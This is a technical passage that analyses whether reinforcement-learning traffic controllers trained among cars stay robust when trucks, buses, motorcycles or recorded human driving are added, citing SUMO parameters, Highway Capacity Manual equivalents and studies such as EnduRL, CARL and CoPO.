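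Groups also vary a good deal around the average. At a penetration rate of 10%, an automated vehicle has nine human-driven ones behind it on average. If 11% of those are semi-trailers, in random order, a group of this size contains none about 35% of the time, one 39% and two or more 26%. Ten cars fill 75 metres. Replacing one car with a semi-trailer lengthens the group to 86.5 metres, more than the imaginary merge has room for, and replacing two lengthens it to 98. A policy that had learned to send one group of ten at a time would overfill this merge almost two-thirds of the time.

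The merge in the example is hypothetical, and a real one does not jam at an exact number of metres. Group sizes also vary by chance even when every vehicle is a car. Vehicles entered the simulated road at random, so the policies trained among groups of many sizes. If each vehicle has a one-in-ten chance of being automated, the number of followers averages nine, with a standard deviation of about nine and a half. A policy that has handled groups of 20 cars will not necessarily fail because of one truck. But chance variation produces both short and long groups, while adding trucks makes the average group longer, so a policy tuned correctly for cars will be slightly too aggressive for mixed traffic.

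### Time to get moving

Metering makes vehicles stop, and heavy vehicles are slow to start again. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at a constant rate a covers a distance d in √(2d/a) seconds. The table gives this time for 50 metres, using SUMO's default vehicle lengths and accelerations. The last column adds the time until the rear of the vehicle has also passed the 50-metre mark, because the road is not free until then.

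| Vehicle | Queue space (m) | Front covers 50 m (s) | Rear has passed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Car | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Coach | 16.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Truck | 9.6 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| City bus | 14.5 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Semi-trailer | 19.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

The semi-trailer's front reaches the point almost 4 seconds after the car's front, and its rear clears the point 5 seconds after the car's rear. The policy makes a new decision every 2.5 seconds, so a release timed for cars could come two decisions too early. Length predicts the delay poorly. A coach is longer than a city bus but clears the point sooner, because SUMO gives the coach an acceleration of 2.0 m/s² and the bus only 1.2 m/s².

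According to SUMO's documentation, its default accelerations are usually comfortable values rather than maximums, and they may need changing for other car-following models. A car driver in a hurry can easily accelerate faster than the default, but a loaded truck probably can't exceed its own default by as much, so the real difference between cars and trucks may be larger than the one in the table.

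With lane changing off, as it was in the 2020 study, vehicles behind a truck can't go faster than it does. By the time a semi-trailer has reached 15 m/s, it and the vehicles behind it are 4.6 seconds later than they would be if the truck were a car. At 2,300 vehicles an hour, one vehicle passes every 1.6 seconds, so the gap in front of the truck has room for almost three cars. Where two lanes merge, vehicles from the other lane can fill part of the gap, but they can't after the last merge because only one lane remains.

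The final single lane also can't carry its full flow if trucks are still accelerating when they enter it, even if every other vehicle is a car. With SUMO's default time headway of 1 second, a lane of cars moving at v metres per second can carry at most about v / (v + 7.5) cars a second, so traffic has to move at about 13 m/s for the lane to carry 2,300 an hour. A car starting from rest reaches that speed in about 5 seconds and 34 metres, while a semi-trailer takes about 13 seconds and 88 metres.

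Traffic lights limit this problem better than automated vehicles do. The green in the 2020 study lasts 4 seconds, which is long enough for two cars. In that time, a semi-trailer at the stop line moves only 8 metres. The vehicle behind it must cover 19 metres to reach the line, so it waits for the next green. An automated vehicle doesn't limit the group behind it in this way, however slowly that group moves.

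### Load on the road

For a truck that does not have to stop, engineers turn to passenger-car equivalents. The American standard is the Highway Capacity Manual, whose formulas for multilane highways appear in NCHRP's *Multilane Highway Segment Analysis Methodology*, from the National Cooperative Highway Research Program. The manual counts a heavy vehicle as 2.0 cars on level ground and 3.0 in rolling terrain. If P is the share of heavy vehicles and E their equivalent, the adjustment factor is

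f = 1 / (1 + P(E − 1)).

Dividing the flow by f gives the number of cars an hour that would load the road equally. If 12% of vehicles are heavy and each counts as two cars, f is 0.893, and 2,200 vehicles an hour load the road as much as 2,464 cars would.

Jams start to form on the simulated road at flows between 2,300 and 2,500 cars an hour. A flow of 2,200 vehicles an hour is below that range if every vehicle counts as one car, but close to the top of it when converted to car equivalents. The safe limit therefore falls to about 2,050 vehicles an hour, and to about 1,850 in rolling terrain. *Incorporating Truck Analysis into the Highway Capacity Manual* lists an older, lower equivalent of 1.5 cars for each truck or bus on level ground. Even that raises the flow to 2,332 cars an hour, just inside the range.

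The conversion suits the simulated road in one respect, since the manual's maximum capacity for a multilane highway, 2,300 cars an hour per lane, is also what the model's final lane carried before it jammed.

A small increase in load can change which controller is best. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested another learned policy on a highway bottleneck where traffic without control began to degrade at about 2,200 vehicles an hour. The new policy did better than the controller from the 2018 benchmark work at inflows up to 2,200, but worse from 2,300. Even with the same number of vehicles, the trucks in the I-24 mix would increase the load by more than the difference between those two inflows.

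### The bridge's own trucks and slopes

The 12% truck share comes from an interstate in Tennessee, and the share on the Bay Bridge could be quite different. A yearly average for the bridge would not be enough, because the relevant figure is the truck share when the merge is close to jamming, and freight companies have good reason to avoid those hours.

Traffic leaving the toll plaza also has to climb from the shoreline to the bridge deck. *HCM Basic Freeway Segments* defines terrain as level if heavy vehicles can keep the same speed as cars. Engineers can use its general values for level or rolling terrain only if no slope of 3% or more is longer than a quarter of a mile and no gentler slope is longer than half a mile. For longer slopes, the manual has separate tables by gradient, length and truck share.

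The next table converts 2,200 vehicles an hour into the equivalent number of cars, using those values for a fleet in which 70% of the heavy vehicles are tractor-trailers. Both slopes are 1 kilometre long.

| Heavy vehicles | Level | 2% upgrade | 3.5% upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,270 | 2,350 | 2,430 |
| 5% | 2,340 | 2,430 | 2,520 |
| 10% | 2,450 | 2,540 | 2,630 |
| 20% | 2,640 | 2,740 | 2,850 |

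On level ground, this flow stays below the critical range with 2% heavy vehicles and enters it with 5%. On the steeper slope, 2% is enough to reach it. Each truck does more damage when trucks are a small share of traffic. In the manual, each one on that slope is equivalent to 6.34 cars when trucks make up 2% of traffic, but only 2.38 when they make up a quarter or more. Researchers therefore can't assume that a 2% truck share would cause a tenth of the loss measured at 20%.

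The tables probably understate the effect of a slope at a metered merge. For most fleets, the passenger-car equivalent barely changes over the first eighth of a mile of climbing and then rises with distance, which is consistent with trucks arriving at speed and slowing down gradually. But if a controller has stopped a truck at the foot of the slope, the slope slows its acceleration from the start. Gravity reduces that acceleration by about 0.2 m/s² on a 2% slope and 0.34 m/s² on a 3.5% slope. A semi-trailer that accelerates from rest at 1.0 m/s² on the level covers 50 metres in 10 seconds. It would need 11.2 seconds on the 2% slope and 12.3 on the 3.5% slope.

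The equivalents already include the effects of length and slow acceleration on moving traffic, so adding this load to the losses in the earlier calculations would count those effects twice. The equivalents are also only approximate near a jam, because engineers calibrated the 2010 edition's values largely on uncongested traffic.

Adding trucks to the simulation would not by itself reproduce the manual's figure. With SUMO's default headway, a car at 10 m/s takes up about 17.5 metres of road, including the gap in front of it, and a semi-trailer takes up 29 metres, 1.7 times as much. At 20 m/s the ratio is 1.4. With the longer gaps that Kesting and colleagues give truck drivers, a truck of the same length is equivalent to about 1.8 cars at 10 m/s. A test that uses SUMO's default trucks may therefore make a policy look more robust than it is.

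### What a car-trained policy would do

The 2020 policies receive counts, gaps and speeds but not vehicle types, so they will tend to let in too many vehicles when traffic has a larger share of buses and trucks than in training. Motorcycles cause them to let in too few. If four of ten vehicles in the merge are motorcycles, and each counts as 0.4 cars (Transport for London's urban value), the ten are equivalent to 7.6 cars, but a policy holds traffic back as if there were ten.

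These errors are not equally harmful. Vinitsky and colleagues report that in their training runs a good policy received a reward of about 10, vehicles that all drove straight into the merge received slightly above 8, and vehicles that mostly stood still received less than 2. A policy that lets in too many trucks can lose everything it gained from metering, but it then does roughly as well as no control. A policy that holds back too much traffic can do far worse. In practice trucks are still more likely to cause trouble, because a few can be enough to start a jam, while it would take a great many motorcycles to make a policy stop traffic altogether.

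Both errors may well be smaller than the calculations suggest, because the policy does not follow a fixed timetable. Most versions receive average speeds from around the merge. If trucks are slow to clear it, those speeds fall, and a policy that has learned to wait when traffic ahead is slow will wait longer, whatever the cause of the slowdown.

The vehicle count also corrects part of the error. In steady traffic, the number of vehicles in the merge equals the inflow multiplied by the time each vehicle spends there. If 2,300 vehicles enter per hour and each takes 12 seconds to get through, the count is about 7.7. If trucks raise the average time to 15 seconds, the count rises to 9.6 and the policy starts to hold traffic back. This correction works for slow vehicles but not for long ones, which take up more road without raising the count.

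Feedback also arrives late. A vehicle takes more than 20 decision steps, or 50 seconds, to travel the length of the road, and the final merge is near the end. At an inflow of 2,400 vehicles an hour, about 33 more enter in that time. The policy can respond quickly to a slow start at the first merge, but by the time a problem at the last merge shows up in the speeds, the vehicles that will worsen it may already be on their way. Jams on this road clear slowly, so a late correction helps much less than an early one.

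The policies also have no memory apart from a timer for how long a vehicle has been standing and a clock for the run. A human operator who saw the merge clear slowly five times in a row would expect the sixth group to be slow too. The 2020 policies can't learn this during a run, because each decision depends only on the current observation. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving later policies a memory, mainly to help the automated vehicles coordinate. Memory could also let a policy infer from recent clearing times that the traffic is heavier than usual.

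Of the versions in the study, the one with minimal observations looks most at risk because, without average speeds, it has the least information for correcting a misleading count. The radar-only policy uses no count and depends entirely on how the vehicles around it move. It let less traffic through when all the vehicles were cars, but it might lose less throughput when trucks are added. The published results don't show which version would be more robust.

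### Slow trucks on the approach

A moving bottleneck is a slow vehicle that holds up those behind it. A truck can become one even on a flat road because of a speed limiter or a cautious driver, and Zhou (2018) studies moving bottlenecks on flat roads in *Effects of Moving Bottlenecks on Traffic Operations on Four-Lane Level Freeway Segments*. A calculation with passenger-car equivalents does not reveal a moving bottleneck. *Incorporating Truck Analysis into the Highway Capacity Manual* points out that the manual reports a single average speed, strictly that of the equivalent stream of cars, and gives no separate speed for trucks.

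A truck's effect on the bottleneck depends on how much slower it is than the cars. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) simulates a highway where a fifth of the vehicles are trucks and top speeds average 23 m/s for cars and 20 m/s for trucks. If the Bay Bridge model had those speeds, a 2-kilometre approach and 2,200 vehicles an hour spread over its four lanes, a truck would take 13 seconds longer than a car to reach the merge. With one vehicle every 6.5 seconds in each lane and no lane changing, about two cars would be stuck behind it by then, too few to matter much. If a climb slowed the truck to 12 m/s, it would take 80 seconds longer than a car, and about a dozen cars would be stuck behind it.

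A truck with a dozen cars behind it resembles an automated vehicle leading its group, except that no policy controls when the truck goes. It may reach the merge just after the automated vehicles in the other lanes have released their groups. But it can also sometimes help, because the empty road in front of it gives the merge time to clear.

An automated vehicle behind a truck also can go no faster than the truck, even when the policy commands acceleration. If 12% of vehicles are heavy and the order is random, about one automated vehicle in eight directly follows a heavy vehicle. The policy was trained behind slow vehicles too, since any car in a queue is slow, but those vehicles usually pulled away as soon as the road was clear.

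Allowing lane changes would let cars pass a slow truck, but it would also let drivers pass the automated vehicles, and that kind of passing caused the sharp loss of outflow in the 2020 test. Painted lines that prevent overtaking would therefore protect the metering but keep cars stuck behind slow trucks. In a simulation with only cars, the lines protect the metering without causing that delay.

### Motorcycles between the lanes

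California allows motorcyclists to ride between lanes of slow or stopped cars. At a metered merge, a motorcyclist can pass the waiting queue and enter without being held back by the automated vehicle at the front. A motorcycle takes up less room in the merge than a car that changes lanes to get past the queue, accelerates more than twice as fast as a car in SUMO, and may not need a place in a lane at all. The direct loss of control is probably small unless there are many motorcycles.

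Motorcycles could have a larger effect on the observations. The radar set has one slot per lane for the nearest vehicle ahead and none for a vehicle between lanes. Depending on how the software assigns it, a passing motorcycle may replace the stationary car ahead in the observation, or appear in two lanes at once. Suppose the queue is standing and a motorcycle passes at 5 m/s. The policy briefly receives data showing a close vehicle ahead moving off, which in training meant that the queue had started to move. An automated vehicle that accelerated in response would have to brake again a moment later, and some policies might release traffic too early.

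The average speeds are less sensitive. If 18 cars are stopped on a stretch of road and two motorcycles ride past them at 8 m/s, the average speed is 0.8 m/s, which still clearly indicates a jam.

A simulation can test these effects only if it lets motorcycles ride between lanes. SUMO's standard lane model does not, so adding motorcycles would only make the traffic lighter and quicker. A policy could then pass the test easily even though no vehicle travelled between lanes.

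### Vehicles or people

The 2020 policies earn the same reward for every vehicle that leaves the road, however many people it carries. Villarreal and colleagues also base the reward on vehicles rather than people, even though their fleet is mixed. This makes little difference when all the vehicles are identical cars, because more cars generally means more people. With buses in the traffic, the number of vehicles getting through can rise while the number of people falls.

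Suppose 2,300 cars an hour cross the bridge with 1.5 people in each, or 3,450 people. Replace 100 of the cars with 50 buses that carry 40 people each. If a bus uses as much road capacity as two cars, the load on the road stays the same. The number of vehicles falls to 2,250, so the road does 2% worse by the policy's measure, but the number of people crossing rises 54% to 5,300. Forty people per bus is a reasonable assumption for a busy route, since in SUMO a standard city bus holds 85 passengers and an articulated one about 150.

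Adding vehicle type to the observations could correct the misleading counts, but a reward of one unit per vehicle would then favor policies that keep buses waiting. Two cars can pass in the time and space that one bus needs, and they earn twice the reward. Over a 1,000-second test, a policy could raise its score by releasing the lanes with the most cars and motorcycles first and leaving buses and trucks in the queue. The car-trained policies cannot do this because they don't observe vehicle type.

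Calculating the reward per person would reverse the preference. A 30-second wait adds 20 minutes of total delay for a bus with 40 people on board and 45 seconds for a car with 1.5 people. A policy trained on this reward should learn to send the bus first, as long as its observations include vehicle type and an estimate of how many people are on board. A transit operator could supply that estimate for its own buses.

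A policy that maximises people per hour would hold trucks back even more readily than one that maximises vehicles per hour, because a semi-trailer usually carries one person and takes up the room of two or more cars. Whoever sets the reward has to decide how much a load of freight is worth compared with a bus full of commuters, a decision that isn't needed in a simulation with only cars.

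## A bottleneck tested with recorded human accelerations

Drivers can differ from those in training even when every vehicle is a car. *EnduRL* (Poudel and colleagues, posted in November 2023 and published at the robotics conference IROS in 2024) tested this kind of shift. The study added accelerations recorded on Interstate 24 to simulated drivers in identical cars, then measured how several existing controllers and a new learned one performed. The existing controllers all lost safety, efficiency and stability, and some did worse than traffic with no automated vehicles. It is less clear how much of the loss came from the drivers, because the number of automated vehicles also changed.

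### From highway recordings to accelerations

The recordings come from I-24 MOTION, a 4.2-mile stretch of highway near Nashville that 276 cameras cover almost without gaps. In *Beyond Simulated Drivers*, the first version of the paper, Poudel and Li (2023) kept only moments when a driver had followed another vehicle in the same lane for at least 5 seconds, was travelling faster than a tenth of the speed limit, and was less than 124 metres behind the vehicle ahead. These conditions exclude free-flowing traffic and cars rolling up to a standing queue. This left 172,000 accelerations at intervals of about 0.1 seconds, or a little under five hours of driving in total.

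About 68% of recorded accelerations were within 0.5 m/s² of zero, compared with 92% of those simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model. This suggests that real drivers spend about a third of their following time noticeably speeding up or slowing down, while simulated drivers spend less than a tenth.

Part of that gap comes from the model's settings. *CARL*, a follow-up study (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024), sets the model's maximum acceleration to 1 m/s², so its drivers cannot accelerate faster than that even on an empty road, except through random noise. Kesting and colleagues and SUMO's defaults both allow cars to accelerate faster. A higher maximum would probably have narrowed the gap, but it would not have made the drivers erratic.

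The recorded accelerations are uncertain too. In the first version of the paper, only 37% of them were within 1 m/s² of zero, and there were extra peaks at 3 to 4 m/s² in both directions. In the final version, 68% are within 0.5 m/s² of zero. Both versions report 172,000 accelerations, so the processing must have changed in between, and the size of the gap depends heavily on that processing.

*Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the project's own team, describes the vehicle tracks as noisy and fragmented, and not yet suited to studying how drivers follow one another over long periods. The system calculates acceleration from changes in position, which magnifies small errors, so some of the hardest braking in the sample may be measurement error. Tracks also break where a tall vehicle hides a lower one from the cameras. A filter that requires 5 unbroken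 seconds of tracking may therefore drop a larger share of the cars near trucks, and those cars matter most for a mixed fleet.

### Putting the accelerations into simulated drivers

Poudel and colleagues perturbed their simulated drivers at random moments instead of replaying the recordings. The drivers follow the usual model most of the time, but each perturbation makes them accelerate or brake at a set rate for a short time. *CARL* gives each human driver between 10 and 30 perturbations in six minutes. Stronger perturbations tend to be shorter, as in the recordings.

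The strength of each perturbation is drawn uniformly from −3 to 3 m/s². In the recordings, strong accelerations were shorter and rarer than weak ones, but uniform sampling does not reproduce their rarity. Magnitudes above 0.5 m/s² make up 83% of the perturbations, compared with 32% of the recorded accelerations.

That does not prove that the traffic as a whole was too rough, because drivers behave normally between perturbations. Perturbations would have to be active about a third of the time to lower the simulated share of accelerations within 0.5 m/s² from 92% to 68%. At 20 perturbations in six minutes, each would last nearly 6 seconds on average. Even if the simulation matched the 68% figure, it would have too much hard braking and too little moderate braking.

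The perturbations also don't depend on the traffic situation. A real driver brakes at 3 m/s² for a reason, usually something ahead, but a simulated driver may do so on a clear road. The effect is drastic in slow traffic, where such braking stops a car moving at 4 m/s in 1.3 seconds. The recordings range from about 3 m/s to highway speed, and how hard people brake surely depends on their speed.

*CARL* partly addresses this. When a driver is less than 5 metres behind the next vehicle, a small neural network trained on the recordings sets the acceleration based on the driver's speed, the distance and the leader's speed. At larger distances, the uniform sampling remains. Training minimised the network's squared error, so its output tends towards the average of what drivers did in the same situation. If some braked hard and others accelerated gently, that average is a mild response that few of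 them gave. The simulated driving is therefore probably calmer than the recordings at close range and rougher at larger distances.

The paper is unclear about whether the new controller was trained with the recorded behaviour. The abstract of the final version describes adding this behaviour to simulations "for training", but the description of the experiments introduces the perturbations during testing, and the first version states that none were used in training. If that is also true of the final version, neither the new controller nor its competitors had trained with the perturbations, and the new controller's advantage comes from its design.

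### The bottleneck result

The test road narrows from eight lanes to four and then to two, in the same proportions as the Bay Bridge model. Like that model, the code builds on Flow and SUMO. Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that their drivers do not change lanes and that the traffic does not mix vehicle types.

They compared six kinds of controller:

- FollowerStopper, designed by hand, holds a set speed and drops slightly below it to open a gap when the vehicle ahead slows.
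- A proportional-integral controller, also hand-designed, estimates the average speed of traffic from its own past speeds and drives close to that.
- Bilateral control balances the gap ahead against the gap behind.
- Linear adaptive cruise control keeps a fixed time gap to the vehicle ahead.
- Earlier learned policies came from Wu and colleagues, using only the vehicle's immediate surroundings, and from Vinitsky and colleagues, using conditions along whole sections of road.
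- The new learned controller comes as two policies, one rewarded for safety and stability and one for efficiency.

Safety is measured by the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and by how hard a vehicle would have to brake to avoid a crash. Efficiency is measured by throughput and miles per gallon. The fuel calculation uses an emission model for a passenger car, so trucks would need a different model.

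Outflow was 1,652 vehicles an hour in all-human traffic. With 5% of vehicles automated, it rose to 1,682 under the earlier learned controller (less than 2%) and 2,086 under the new one (26%). The smaller increase could easily be chance in an average of five runs. The new policy's fuel economy was worse. Its reward depends on the automated vehicle's own speed and acceleration, not on the fuel that the drivers behind it burn.

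*EnduRL*'s headline improvements of up to 66% in safety and 54% in efficiency come from different policies, so an operator would have to choose between them.

The loss of the earlier controller's benefit can't be attributed to recorded human behaviour alone, because the simulations differ in other ways. The best policy of this type gained 33% in the 2018 benchmark, but with 10% of vehicles automated, twice the rate here, and on a road that ended in one lane. The outflow here, 1,652 vehicles an hour over two exit lanes, is 826 per lane, about half of what the single exit lane of the 2020 model discharged when jammed. Isolating the effect of the drivers would require running the same policy on this road at the same penetration rate, with and without perturbations.

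### What the ring can separate

The other test road is a single-lane ring with 22 cars, much like the circular track in the earlier experiment with real drivers. It comes closer to isolating the effect of driver behaviour. Throughput on a ring is the number of cars per kilometre multiplied by their average speed, so a change in speed directly changes throughput.

*CARL* reports average speeds before and after the perturbations begin, with one automated car throughout. The earlier learned policy, which was built for standard drivers, averaged 4.88 m/s among them and 3.35 m/s among perturbed drivers, a drop of 31%. The new efficiency policy was slower than the earlier one among standard drivers, at 4.37 m/s, but faster among perturbed drivers, at 3.95 m/s, a drop of only 10%.

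The next table compares each controller with all-human traffic with the same drivers. The gains with standard drivers come from Poudel and Li, and those with perturbed drivers come from *CARL*, which used a slightly denser ring and a revised version of the new policy.

| Controller | Automated cars | Gain, standard drivers | Gain, perturbed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 1 | 45% | 30% |
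| Proportional-integral | 1 | 49% | 36% |
| Bilateral control | 4 | 47% | 41% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 9 | 47% | 44% |
| Earlier learned policy | 1 | 47% | 6% |
| New learned policy | 1 | 47% | 26% |

The six controllers perform almost identically with standard drivers. With perturbed drivers, both learned policies lose more performance than any of the hand-designed controllers. Bilateral control and adaptive cruise control had an easier test because they were used with more automated cars, which left fewer human drivers to disturb the traffic. The other two hand-designed controllers still beat the new learned policy with only a single automated car.

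So a change in driver behaviour alone removed most of the earlier policy's gain, but traffic became worse than with no automated cars only when there were more automated cars. At a penetration rate of 40%, *EnduRL* reports 338 vehicles an hour for the earlier learned controller and 986 for all-human traffic. On a 260-metre ring, 338 vehicles an hour corresponds to an average speed of 4 km/h.

*CARL* repeated the test with ten runs and got 456 vehicles an hour against 988. The runs varied widely (standard deviation 245), but the gap is about seven times the standard error, so the collapse is real. With the perturbations unchanged, the policy's throughput fell from 1,048 vehicles an hour at 5% to 791 at 20% and 456 at 40%. The new policy's throughput rose from 1,242 to 1,430 over the same range.

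The comparison at 40% favours the new controller in another way. Above 5%, the automated cars drive in a row. For the new controller, the researchers trained a separate policy for the cars behind the first one, and this policy receives the position and speed of every car in the row. *CARL* lists only one network for the earlier policy, so eight of its nine cars presumably followed another automated car while using a policy built to follow a human. If each car leaves a little extra room in case the one ahead brakes, the extra room adds up along the row.

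*CARL* also states that every controller tested can stabilise traffic when the cars it controls drive in a row. If so, the collapse requires both the perturbations and the higher penetration rate. But the paper doesn't report throughput for nine automated cars among standard drivers, which is needed to check this.

Changing the penetration rate is sometimes less harmful. In *Learning Eco-Driving Strategies at Signalized Intersections*, Jayawardana and Wu (2022) trained automated vehicles to save fuel at traffic lights, then tested them with the same simulated drivers at penetration rates not used in training. At 25% penetration, the automated vehicles still delivered at least half of the fuel and emission savings available at 100%. This doesn't contradict the ring study, because traffic lights impose an order on traffic that a ring lacks.

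### A forecast that depends on human spacing

The new controller has its own weakness at high penetration rates, in the classifier that uses the vehicles in the 50 metres ahead to predict the state of traffic one second later. The classifier relies on human drivers leaving too little room when slowing down and too much when speeding up. As a result, the gaps between vehicles shrink with distance ahead when congestion is forming and grow when it is dissolving.

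In tests the classifier was right about 95% of the time, but Poudel and colleagues found that it became less accurate as the share of automated vehicles rose. Automated vehicles don't make the human errors that produce the pattern. At the ring's density, the 50-metre zone holds about four vehicles. If automated vehicles are scattered at random, as in the bottleneck, the chance that all four are human-driven is 81% when 5% of vehicles are automated, but only 13% when 40% are.

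A truck would cause an error sooner, because one long vehicle in the zone is enough. Suppose the distances from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next are 14, 12, 10 and 8 metres, a steady decrease that clearly indicates congestion is forming. If the third vehicle ahead is a semi-trailer instead of a car, with the same gap behind it, the distances become 14, 12, 21.5 and 8 metres. They no longer decrease steadily, although every driver behaves exactly as before. The classifier can't correct for this because it doesn't receive vehicle lengths.

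### Replacing the surrounding drivers altogether

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) changed the surrounding drivers more drastically. They trained traffic in which every vehicle learns, then replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles with ones that follow fixed rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. They aimed for realistic traffic rather than less congestion, and measured the share of vehicles that reached their destination without crashing or leaving the road.

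They compared two training methods. In independent training, each vehicle maximises its own reward. In the new method, CoPO, it maximises

cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × average reward of its neighbours.

At φ = 0° a vehicle maximises only its own reward, and at 90° only its neighbours' reward. Training adjusts the distribution from which each vehicle draws its φ. This is a form of randomised training, because each vehicle learns among others that vary in how much weight they give to their neighbours' rewards.

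| Road layout | Independent, no replacement | Independent, 75% replaced | CoPO, no replacement | CoPO, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 71% | 50% | 74% | 71% |
| Intersection | 60% | 54% | 79% | 82% |
| Tollgate | 83% | 40% | 86% | 85% |
| Bottleneck | 72% | 65% | 80% | 70% |
| Parking lot | 61% | 50% | 65% | 39% |

At the tollgate, replacing a quarter of the independently trained vehicles cut the success rate from 83% to 44%, while the rate for CoPO vehicles barely changed. Peng and colleagues conclude that their method yields more robust policies, and the results support this for three of the five layouts. In the bottleneck, however, CoPO lost about 10 percentage points and independent training about 8, and in the parking lot CoPO lost more than twice as much as independent training. Variety in training helped against some unfamiliar drivers but not others, even on the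 same roads.

If the success rate includes the rule-based vehicles, some of the losses may be their own crashes rather than failures of the trained policies. A run with only rule-based drivers would have shown how well they perform on their own.

The most realistic simulated drivers may not make the best training partners. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a single automated vehicle to drive fast and safely on a highway, each among one of eight kinds of simulated driver, and tested every policy among all eight. In tests among drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy trained among those same drivers scored lower than five of the others. Three of those five had been trained among drivers copied from data, and these drivers crashed in 45% to 63% of simulations. Policies trained among drivers with uniformly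 random accelerations did poorly.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult traffic helps training as long as it keeps some structure. The obvious next step after *EnduRL* is to train on its perturbations. These are less extreme than fully random drivers, since normal car-following resumes between them, but making them stronger or more frequent would not necessarily produce a more robust controller. And if training on the test conditions doesn't always give the best result in them, a policy can match a specialist trained on those conditions and still fall well short of what is achievable.

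### From different drivers to different vehicles

The perturbations resemble trucks in one respect, because both make the vehicle ahead accelerate differently than in training. The ring results show that a policy can perform as well as any other among standard drivers but lose nearly all its advantage when the drivers change, with nothing in its observations to indicate the change.

But the perturbations are brief and largely cancel out over a few minutes, because a driver who brakes too hard is as likely to accelerate too hard a moment later. A loaded truck is slow at every start and always takes up extra length, so a policy that copes with random disturbances could still release traffic too early behind every truck. Testing with perturbed cars measures how a controller copes with variation around the usual behaviour, not with the shift in average behaviour that a different vehicle mix causes.

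For the same reason, a controller that fails among perturbed cars will not necessarily fail among trucks. Heavy vehicles can't accelerate at 3 m/s² from a standstill, and a truck driver who sees a queue ahead has good reason to slow down gradually. Traffic behind a truck may therefore be smoother than any traffic in *EnduRL*. The earlier learned policy, which reacted badly to sudden changes, might cope quite well with a truck that makes none, as long as it gives the truck enough time to get moving.

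Poudel and colleagues list mixed vehicle types and lane changing as future work in *CARL*. According to the 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, research on reinforcement learning for mixed traffic still concentrates on controlling the automated vehicle rather than producing diverse behaviour in the vehicles around it.

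## Intersection controllers trained among mixed vehicle types

*Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination* (2024), by some of the *EnduRL* researchers, trained automated cars to keep a city intersection moving without traffic lights, among human-driven cars, vans, pickups and trucks. The study is also the source of the I-24 vehicle mix used in the bottleneck estimates above. Other researchers keep the lights and use a learned policy to set them. Some of this work comes from India, where motorcycles are common and many drivers ignore lanes.

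### Four intersections with the lights off

Islam and colleagues simulated four real intersections in SUMO, each with 16 to 21 incoming lanes and no working signals, as in a power failure. Demand came from real traffic data and ranged from 789 to 1,157 vehicles an hour, which is light for that many lanes. Intersection I, the busiest, receives about 55 vehicles per lane per hour, but it still gridlocks without signals because vehicles on crossing paths block one another.

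| Type | Share | Length (m) | Width (m) | Mass (t) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 70% | 5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Van | 15% | 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Semi-trailer | 11% | 16.5 | 2.55 | 15 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Pickup | 3% | 5.8 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Truck | 1% | 7.1 | 2.4 | 12 | 1.3 | 4 |

Vans and pickups accelerate and brake exactly like cars and are less than a metre longer, so 88% of this traffic drives like cars. The meaningful variety comes from the other 12%, which are semi-trailers and trucks. The Intelligent Driver Model, which controls the human-driven vehicles, has no term for mass, so a full truck moves like an empty one.

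A city intersection would probably have fewer semi-trailers than an interstate, and it would have buses, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians, none of which appear in the simulation.

### Stop or Go

All the automated vehicles are passenger cars. More than 30 metres from the intersection, they follow the same model as the human drivers. Within that distance, the policy chooses between full acceleration (Go) and braking at u²/(2d) (Stop), where u is the car's speed and d is its distance to the intersection. Braking at this rate brings the car to rest at the entrance. A car 30 metres away at 10 m/s would brake at 1.7 m/s².

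For each direction of traffic, the policy observes the length of the queue, the average waiting time, and whether a vehicle is occupying the intersection. It also observes the car's own distance to the entrance. The reward at each step is

α × h + c,

where h is the average waiting time in the car's own direction, counted as positive for Go and negative for Stop, α is a weight, and c is −1 if the car's move conflicts with another vehicle's and 0 otherwise. The longer a queue has waited, the more a car at its head gains by going. If cars on crossing paths all choose Go, a fixed rule gives priority according to waiting time and queue length.

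As in the bottleneck studies, the observation doesn't include vehicle types, but the occupancy signal partly compensates. From a standing start, at the acceleration in the table, a car needs 5.2 seconds to clear an intersection 30 metres wide, and a semi-trailer needs 9.6. The occupancy signal stays on until the vehicle has left, so a policy that waits for an empty intersection gives a truck the extra time it needs without identifying it as a truck. However, the policy can't predict that a vehicle about to enter will take almost twice as long as a car.

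The training algorithm, Rainbow DQN, estimates the value of each action as described at the start for traffic lights, with several refinements. For example, it more often replays the experiences it predicted least accurately, and it estimates the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. Islam and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penetration rate from 10% to 90%. Each training run took 20 to 30 hours, and they tested each policy in ten runs of 1,000 seconds each.

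### Waiting times with and without signals

These are the average waiting times in seconds. The first two columns contain only human-driven vehicles.

| Intersection | Signals | No signals | 10% automated | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 37 | 128 | 122 | 91 | 39 | 23 | 13 |
| II | 61 | 26 | 32 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| III | 51 | 113 | 105 | 63 | 50 | 40 | 31 |
| IV | 40 | 101 | 54 | 50 | 9 | 18 | 10 |

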